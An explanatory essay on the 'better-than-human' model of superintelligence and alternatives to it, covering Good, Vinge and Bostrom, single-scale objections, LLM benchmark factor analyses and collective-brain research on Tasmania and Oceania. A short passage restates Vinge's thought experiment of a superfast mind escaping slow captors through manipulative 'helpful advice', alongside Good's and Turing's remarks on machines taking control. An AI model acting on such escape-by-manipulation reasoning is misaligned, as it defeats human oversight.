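# Superintelligence as "better than human": criticisms and alternative ways to describe rising machine intelligence

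## What the better-than-human model says

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect far above the human level. Computer scientists and philosophers have written about the possibility for some seventy years. In much of that writing, the author treats the human mind as a threshold, asks when machines will pass it, and expects society to change beyond recognition from about that moment. We call this the better-than-human model. It holds that the way to understand the consequences of machine intelligence is to ask when, and by how much, machines surpass individual humans. No single author defends every part of the model, and its founders added qualifications that popular accounts tend to omit.

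### From Turing to Vinge

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, had described a specific mechanism by 1959, according to Muehlhauser. Good (1962) presented it as a series of budgets. The first would pay for a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that amount would pay for one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would pay for a baby Newton. This machine would be educated, taught how it works, and asked to design a larger and more economical machine. Good thought there would be "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

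The widely quoted version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so effectively that capability rises at an accelerating rate, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations sometimes omit this proviso.

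Good's definition of ultraintelligence is stricter than his argument requires. He needed only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine would start the same loop even if it wrote poetry badly, though it would not be ultraintelligent in his sense.

Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that one would exist within the twentieth century and would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, but people continued to expect that such a machine would transform society.

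Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave that expectation its best-known name, the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence, causing a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. These entities could be computers alone, large networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved. He based his argument on evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals.

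In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a singularity, meaning the point to which ever faster technological progress seemed to lead. Vinge thought this was still "normal progress" and defined the singularity differently: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He also described a future without superhuman intelligence. If engineers never managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. In Vinge's view, then, technology can keep advancing only with superhuman minds.

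He also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. A human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster has what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which he could describe only by analogy, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

### Bostrom's markers and forms

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) turned these ideas into a systematic theory. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote as the formal version of Good's idea. The definition is a little looser than Good's, since "virtually all" allows some exceptions. Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that will probably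 pass through "Humanville Station", or human-level intelligence, without stopping or even slowing down.

What happens after the station is the subject of the book's fourth chapter, which places four markers along the path of a single system.

| Marker | What the machine can do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Roughly matches a representative adult who has today's information sources and technical aids | One person, tools included |
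| Crossover | Contributes more to its own further improvement than outsiders do | The people working on it |
| Civilisation baseline | Matches the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity | All of humanity |
| Strong superintelligence | Vastly exceeds that combined capability | All of humanity |

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates crossover with a hypothetical example about Google. If Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time. They then make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is very little feedback. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would be at or near crossover.

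Bostrom puts the general relation in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort before crossover and the system supplies most of it afterwards, so effort then grows with the system's intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low enough for the system to go from human level to superintelligence in somewhere between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades or centuries.

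Bostrom compares machines with all of humanity as well as with one person, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Only one of his four markers, the human baseline, refers to an individual, and even that individual has a computer and a library. Critics who say he forgot about society would be misreading him.

The same is true of his account of how an intellect can be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the series, summarises the ways. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom estimates that an emulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice at any speed. Bostrom explains it by comparison with other species, saying that its thinking is at least as far above ours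 as ours is above that of chimpanzees or elephants.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Nobody there has to be cleverer than the cleverest people here for the civilisation as a whole to count as superintelligent. He adds that the threshold is relative to the present. Modern humanity might already come close to it if measured against the Pleistocene, when the world's population was at most a thousandth of today's.

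Bostrom treats the three forms of superintelligence as equivalent in what they can eventually reach, because each could in time build the other two. But the speed and quality forms compare a mind with a human mind, while the collective form compares a society with an earlier society, which is already close to a different model.

### Four premises

Taken as a whole, the better-than-human model rests on four premises:

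1. One scale is enough to rank all intelligences.
2. The individual human is the right mark on that scale.
3. Passing that mark is what transforms society.
4. The main consequences follow from the size of the gap between machines and people.

Graphs of exploding intelligence assume a single scale, though the assumption is easy to miss. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such graphs plot intelligence on the vertical axis against time, which requires some linear ordering of intelligence. Definitions of superintelligence can often do without one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades machines within one class of problems at a time: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman, and optimal, where no better performance is possible. A superintelligence is then a system that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. (The definition allows for optimal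 performance because in some domains, such as noughts and crosses, even perfect play cannot beat a competent person.) Such a system ranks above people however one weights the domains. The difficulty arises with machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others, because saying that one of them has reached the human baseline requires an overall ranking.

Authors differ on which humans to compare machines with. Good chose the cleverest person alive, while Bostrom's baseline is a representative adult with modern tools. In a 2025 statement quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Google DeepMind describes artificial general intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", but doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. A machine could meet the loosest of these standards years before any machine meets the strictest.

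Vinge is the clearest source for the claim that greater-than-human intelligence transforms society, since he names it as the precise cause of the change. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) was more specific about timing. It drew intelligence as a staircase, with humans on one step and the machine climbing past them, and told readers that the first news of human-level AI might come only shortly before a machine far surpassed us.

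The staircase also illustrates the premise about the gap. In this picture, people cannot hope to understand the power of a machine even two steps up, so nobody can know what a machine much higher would do. The argument depends entirely on the number of steps, so it assumes more than a ranking, which gives only the order. The steps must have a known size for someone to claim that a machine is ten steps up and that ten is much worse than two.

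The premises can fail separately. Even if intelligence has no single scale, a machine that was superhuman only at designing computers might still set off Good's loop. Or there might be a single scale, but passing human level on it might change little because something else was holding progress back.

### Why the model appeals

The better-than-human model, which pictures intelligence as a staircase, is vivid and needs no mathematics. People have lifelong experience of being cleverer than a dog and less clever than a colleague, but no experience of the world economy doubling in a fortnight.

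The model also describes an event, so a forecast of when it will happen can be wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Definitions of the human level differ so much that people might struggle to recognise the event, but a date and a rough standard are more than most futurists offer.

The model's main merit, though, is that it directs attention to control. The theme appears in Turing's remark and Good's proviso, but Vinge thought Good had not followed it far enough, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This argument needs a comparison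 between minds because it depends on one party out-thinking the other, and a table of economic statistics would not have suggested it.

### The alternative

The other approach is to track what a whole civilisation, with its people, machines, knowledge and institutions, can do and how fast that changes.

"Intelligence" in this approach is closer to the wider of two senses distinguished by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, the ability to achieve goals by any means and not only by thinking. Its central forecast is faster growth, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists first among three impacts of human-level AI. Bostrom knew the approach, as Vinge did. He opens his book with the history of economic growth, which has twice shifted to a much faster mode, and reports that a third shift of similar size would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. He then leaves the subject because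 his is "not a book about 'technological acceleration'" and he thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously than curves fitted to the past. He grants that a doubling time of weeks is hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. The two descriptions may therefore fit the same future, though they differ over what to measure on the way there.

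A growth rate is the proportional increase of a quantity per year. The doubling time expresses the same fact in years. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, g is 0.03 and output doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in about 2.6 years. The difference compounds quickly: over the 23 years in which the slower economy doubles, the faster one grows more than four hundredfold.

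Economic output is an imperfect measure of what a civilisation can do, because the price of a new medicine may greatly understate its importance. But the calculation doesn't use the human mind as a reference point, and an economy's growth rate could rise from 3% to 30% over many years without machines overtaking people on any particular day.

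## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

The better-than-human model depends on ranking one mind above another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, deny that anyone can do this in a principled way once the minds differ enough. They criticize what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has at least a rough place in a single order from less to more intelligent. They object to the phrase "human level" and, more fundamentally, to the idea of general intelligence behind it.

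### The case against a single scale

Critics argue that "human level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people change it, as they did with chess, which once counted as a pinnacle of human intellect. When computers mastered chess, observers decided it had not been such a good test.

The "better than human" standard turns out to be vague when you try to apply it properly. You would have to list the kinds of cognitive task, give each a weight, score the system on each, and combine the results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one such formula, Model X, gives the system a score of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives it a very different score.

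Critics call the human standard unprincipled because it singles out one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard. Humans also have a peculiar mix of strengths and weaknesses. People pick up language easily but struggle with abstract logic, hold very little in working memory, read and calculate slowly, and soon lose skills they don't use. A standard based on human minds therefore favours whatever our species happens to be good at.

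Intelligence would be easier to rank on one scale if a single measurable capacity underlay performance in every domain, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they describe the human mind as ready for some intellectual operations and poorly equipped for others. Picking out objects in a cluttered room and grasping things with five fingers both take extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear that these abilities belong in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving them out would exclude a large part of human cognition. IQ tests don't settle the matter, since language models can already score above the human average on them and few people would accept that as proof of human-level intelligence.

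One definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. By this definition humans are fairly specialised, since we could achieve almost none of our goals in the deep sea or interstellar space. There is no natural list of goals and environments, or natural way to weight them.

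They conclude that a single failure or success is weak evidence of a machine's overall ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people do with optical illusions. They say their claim that a single scale loses a lot of information holds to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, and researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on it.

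The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017. He compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of being, which put fish below mammals and mammals below people. A modern chart of evolution looks more like a disk, with every living species on the rim after some three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. There is no accepted way to rank them, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

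Even if nobody can rank a parrot against an octopus, it doesn't follow that no two minds can be ranked. Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, so a general mind will always lose to specialised ones at their specialities. He may be right, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to beat humans, and it could do that while losing to a dedicated chess program at chess. Kelly compares minds to machines that do physical work. As a class, those machines outdo the human body and have changed physical work enormously, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

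The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in his 2011 parody "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at many things, including improving the theory, and becomes able to take over the world. The story sounds silly because "better" mostly describes what we want, and there is no reason to expect a single discovery to improve health, businesses and armies. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" often means little more than betterness at mental tasks. His objection would stand even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, because a ranking can summarise many separate abilities that share no common ingredient for an engineer to increase.

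### A formal measure and its weights

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed the best-known formal measure of general intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
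- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the final score.

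The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it, so success in simple environments counts most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Their choice is reasonable, but someone who cares mainly about surgery or diplomacy has no obvious reason to weight tasks by the length of the program that describes them.

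K also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program's length varies with the language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians can often ignore. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply a weight by 1,024.

Suppose environment A takes 10 bits to describe in one language and environment B takes 12, while in another language A takes 12 and B takes 10. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so A has four times the weight of B in the first language and a quarter of it in the second. One agent earns 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, and a rival earns 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B. Counting only these two environments, the agent beats the rival by 3.9 to 2.6 in the first language and loses by 2.1 to 2.9 in the second.

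Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly where the weights enter, even in a definition that doesn't refer to humans.

### What the objection damages

A smaller example shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each family of tasks. Suppose a human scores 5 on each of three families, an even machine scores 6 on each, and an uneven machine scores 9, 4 and 2.

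| Weights on the three families | Uneven machine (9, 4, 2) | Human (5, 5, 5) | Even machine (6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.6 | 5 | 6 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.2 | 5 | 6 |

The uneven machine scores above, at or below human level, depending on the row. If the last two families have equal weights, it scores above the human whenever the first family gets more than a third of the total weight. The even machine scores above the human in every row, and would under any other weights.

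The same arithmetic affects forecasts. If each of the uneven machine's scores rises by one point a year, someone who cares only about the first family will say that the machine reached human level four years ago, while someone who cares only about the last will say that it is still three years away. Their dates differ by seven years even though they agree on every measurement.

So the objection is much stronger against "human-level" than against "superintelligent", if a superintelligent machine is one that is better than humans at everything relevant. Identifying such a machine doesn't require weighting the tasks or comparing scores across them, only knowing who did better on each. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of comparison themselves when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible metric.

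The word "relevant" can't be dropped, however, because no agent beats a different one in every possible environment. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone could devise an environment that rewards only what the second agent did. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks are relevant. But people who disagree about how much science matters compared with persuasion can still agree that both are relevant, which is easier than agreeing on how to weight them.

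Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to remain better than machines in some areas for as long as their architectures differ. If they are right, there may never be a machine that outperforms people in every area. But this is a forecast, and Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions.

### The reply from correlation

Defenders of a single scale don't have to claim that every mind has an exact position on it. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) by treating concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. People don't list these claims separately because they are nearly always true or false together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may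 have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting, but it still makes sense to talk about strength.

Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as the general factor, or g. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, which correlate at 0.76. A correlation of 0.72 means that about half the variation in one score goes along with variation in the other, so a brilliant writer may still be unable to do maths. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, and says it is fair to find this either surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

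He expects the pattern to hold for machines too. A larger neural network with a better design and more training data should improve at many tasks at once, which is why GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at nearly everything. He doesn't claim that a future system would beat people in every way, and points out that humans don't beat chimpanzees in every way either.

Alexander and the philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest. In his clear cases, such as Einstein and a toddler, one side is better at practically everything, and in his unclear cases each side is better at something. They disagree about which kind of case the comparison between machines and people will be. A forum reply, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, argues that AI models combine distinct functions, so anyone who cares that a model lacks memory, vision or motor skills should describe it with several factors.

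An intelligence explosion may not require intelligence to be a single factor. Alexander compares it to a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still, and we can see why without a theory of strength. A commenter on that reply thinks the argument is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities.

### Factor analysis of benchmark scores

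When Kelly wrote his essay, the experts he asked told him they had no metric for intelligence. Researchers now have several for AI systems, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, as well as large tables of benchmark results. They can use these to test whether machine abilities rise together.

The usual method treats each model as a person taking an exam and each benchmark as a test. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this sum captures a share of

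r + (1 − r)/K

of the total. Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79 would give 81%. Factor analysis is a close relative that sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and looks only at what the tests have in common.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong common factor among 591 language models, and newer studies have looked for one in other samples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models under uniform conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same firm, so its result is not fully independent of Zhu's. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity.

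| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, as cited by Krakauer | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creativity domains | One-factor extraction | 81.5% |
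| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

(A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu's 96 come from 89 distinct models.)

Krakauer says that in people the largest component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. On these figures, a single number describes the differences between language models better than it describes the differences between humans. This is good evidence that machine abilities are not too scattered to rank, at least for the kinds of machine and test in the table.

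Some of the correlation comes from progress over time. Recent models do better than early ones across the board, so a sample that mixes them will show a strong common factor even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over release dates, the largest component fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be between zero and more than 30 points.

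Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that controlling for size in that work lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The common factor shrinks under all these corrections but doesn't disappear.

The number of further factors depends heavily on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them variants of the same few originals. They tested how well each structure separated right from wrong answers not used to fit it, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor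 for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95.

Zhu hid the results of four benchmarks based on professional or multi-step work, one at a time, and predicted them from the other eleven. The gain from extra factors was again modest. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. With a different family of statistical models, the average did better than the factors.

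After removing the common component, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative. He took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but much of the negative correlation results from the method. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

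The correlations that stayed positive were between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and between school arithmetic and coding. Krakauer also found a weaker common factor among models released since September 2024, but that group contained only four models, and he treats the result as unconfirmed.

Even a very strong common factor doesn't show that there is a common cause. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Psychologists have proposed several ways the scores could correlate without such a capacity. Tests may draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, or different abilities may help one another develop. Language models' scores may also correlate because the models learn from much of the same text and their developers work to improve scores on the same benchmarks.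 The data therefore don't refute Hanson's objection. Models can improve at everything together because companies spend more money and computing power on all of it.

These studies also don't show that people and machines can be ranked on one scale, as the better-than-human model requires, because every subject in the table is a language model. The common factor ranks those models against one another, but it can't place a person among them unless test scores correlate in the same way for people. There is good reason to doubt that they do. A person who can answer graduate-level questions in physics, law and medicine has almost certainly learned to count the objects on a table and tie a pair of shoes, while a language model that gives the same answers may be able to do neither.

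## Individual minds and the abilities of societies

Even if people and machines could be fairly placed on one scale, the better-than-human model would still need its second premise, that the individual human is the right benchmark. This premise is doubtful because people do very little alone. They work with tools they didn't invent, in organisations they didn't found, using knowledge that took thousands of years to collect. A machine could out-think any one person and still fall far short of what people achieve together.

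### Two senses of intelligence

Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, worries that the usual vocabulary distorts how people think about AI, and he considers "intelligence" itself a muddled term. In 2022 he separated two senses of it:

- Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive ability, or what one mind can do by thinking. This is roughly what IQ tests try to measure.
- Intelligence 2 is goal-achieving ability, with tools and organisation included.

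Individual cognitive ability is part of the ability to achieve goals, since thinking well helps with most goals. But some goals need more than thought. Vinding's examples are constructing a large building and sending a spaceship to the Moon. The best rocket engineer alive, if stranded on an uninhabited island, could still work out the trajectory, but she would have no fuel, no alloys, and no mine or furnace to make alloys with. Her cognitive ability would be unchanged, but she would be far less able to achieve her goals.

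No single engineer knows how to make every part of a spacecraft. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, which introduces research on animals, humans and machines, discusses this kind of knowledge, which a group has but no single member does.

Vinding also imagines the opposite change, in which minds improve and everything else stays the same. If we all woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and we would have no more energy available. People might then improve their machines more quickly, but he thinks physics limits how much they could improve them, because most machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum possible efficiency. Efficiency can therefore double fewer than three times from 15%, and only once from 40%, before it reaches the limit.

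The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Some technologies are much further from their limits. In principle, a heat pump could keep a house 10°C warmer than the air outside using about a thirtieth as much energy as it delivers in heat, while ordinary heat pumps use about a quarter. Many inventions, such as vaccines and telephones, mattered because they did something new, which nobody could have predicted from the efficiency of older machines.

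The distinction is useful because people can shift from one sense to the other without noticing. Someone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, observes that machines are reasoning better, and concludes that they are getting better at achieving goals of every kind. A defender of the better-than-human model can fill this gap by arguing that a mind that thinks well enough can get whatever else it needs by persuading, paying or tricking the people who have it. Vinge's prisoner, who escapes by giving his captors advice, is an example. But the defender then has to show how quickly such a mind could use its thinking to get physical resources such as fuel and furnaces.

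### The same brain for 20,000 years

Vinding argues mainly from history. Human brains don't seem to have become significantly larger or more advanced in the past 20,000 years, and some groups who lived before then may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Technology changed enormously over the same period. By the estimates he uses, income per person was only about 50% higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, but by 1950 it was more than ten times its level in 1500. He concludes that the growth came mainly from accumulated culture, better tools and a larger population.

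This is hard to fault as an account of what changed, because something that stayed the same can't explain why one century differed from another. But a constant factor can still be necessary. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't, though neither would burn without it.

A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Suppose that

growth rate of knowledge = c × N × h

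where N is the number of people working on new ideas, h is how good each of them is at it, and c is a constant. If h never changes, N accounts for every change in the growth rate there has ever been. Yet doubling h would double the growth rate. Nobody can tell from history whether this formula is right or whether h should count for much less, because nobody can measure the effect of something that has never varied.

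A factor that stays constant can still limit output. Human brains may have done so, but they can't have set a fixed ceiling, because output grew while brains stayed the same. Societies must have been able to raise any such limit by adding people, educating them or giving them better tools.

Brain size is also a crude measure of what minds can do. Most adults today can read, do long division and follow an argument about percentages, and they owe these individual cognitive abilities to their culture. As Vinding acknowledges, it is inborn talent that has stayed roughly constant, so he can't treat the growth of culture and of individual ability as wholly separate.

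### The collective brain

One way to learn more is to compare societies whose members have similar brains but which differ in size or organisation. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, think of a society as a collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a view in which innovations emerge from networks of people and don't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. People understand the things they use less well than they think, but solutions can still accumulate if learners copy selectively. Big advances mostly come from lucky accidents and new combinations of old ideas. The process depends on how well people are connected, how accurately they copy one another, and how varied their ideas are.

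Henrich had published a mathematical model of part of this process in 2004. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) describes and criticises it. In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. Most do worse than the person they copy, but errors vary, and occasionally someone does better. The next generation then copies the best learner. A larger group has more chances to produce an exceptional learner.

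If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by an average of

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far the typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill improves when the result is positive. Improvement takes at least 84 learners if α is five times β, and at least 616 for a harder skill where α is seven times β. A group below the threshold gets worse at the skill with each generation, even though its members are as clever as before.

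### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated rubbish heaps there and found no fish bones from the past 3,500 years or so. Pointed bone tools disappeared at about the same time. Henrich argued that the isolated population had become too small to keep its skills. He said that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people across the strait on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

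Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced the "hundreds" to a rough guess by Jones that combined several mainland tribes. Systematic counts of the tools that Aboriginal groups used to get food look very different:

| Group | Kinds of tool | Total parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
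| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians are definitely known to have given up, and they were easy to make. A toolmaker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making bark canoes and woven baskets, which is much harder. If they did stop fishing, they may have had good reasons, because seals and shellfish were plentiful. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood even near the coast, and their population grew rapidly.

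Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanian toolkit was at the low end of the normal range. The number of kinds of tools supports this conclusion better than the number of parts, since three of the other groups had two to four times as many parts as the Tasmanians. But five groups are too few to settle the question, and Tasmania no longer looks like the clear natural experiment that Henrich described.

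### Toolkits elsewhere

Pacific islands are a better place to test the idea because the sea makes it fairly easy to tell who belongs to a population. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact. The societies had between 13 and 71 kinds of tools. Kline and Boyd also counted the tools' parts. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Larger populations, such as Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. The pattern held after Kline and Boyd accounted for the risk of food shortages and how thoroughly researchers had studied each society.

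Mark Collard, later one of the theory's main critics, found the same pattern among 40 small farming and herding societies. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, on logarithmic scales.

Hunter-gatherers are another matter. In their 2016 review, Collard and colleagues list eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation:

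| Sample | Did population size explain the technology? |
|---|---|
| 10 farming societies in Oceania | Yes |
| 40 farming and herding societies | Yes |
| 20 recent hunter-gatherer groups | No, risk of food shortage did |
| The same 20 groups, with further measures | No, risk and mobility did |
| Fishing in central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | No, changing costs and benefits fitted better |
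| 85 groups in western North America | No, environmental risk did |
| 49 hunter-gatherer groups on several continents | No, once the researchers allowed for risk and mobility |
| Stone points in Texas over about 12,600 years | No, global temperature did |

The six negative results are not fully independent, since the fourth study reuses the third's data. Henrich objected that estimates of hunter-gatherer populations are unreliable. Collard and colleagues reply that most of these estimates came from the same methods as the estimates for farmers, whose results Henrich's side cites.

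Some individual cases are also hard to reconcile with the theory. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* points to two Inuit groups in which only a few hundred people could learn from one another, yet both made complex implements. Henrich's formula is consistent with these cases if the implements were easier to copy than they look, but this explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured α and β for a harpoon.

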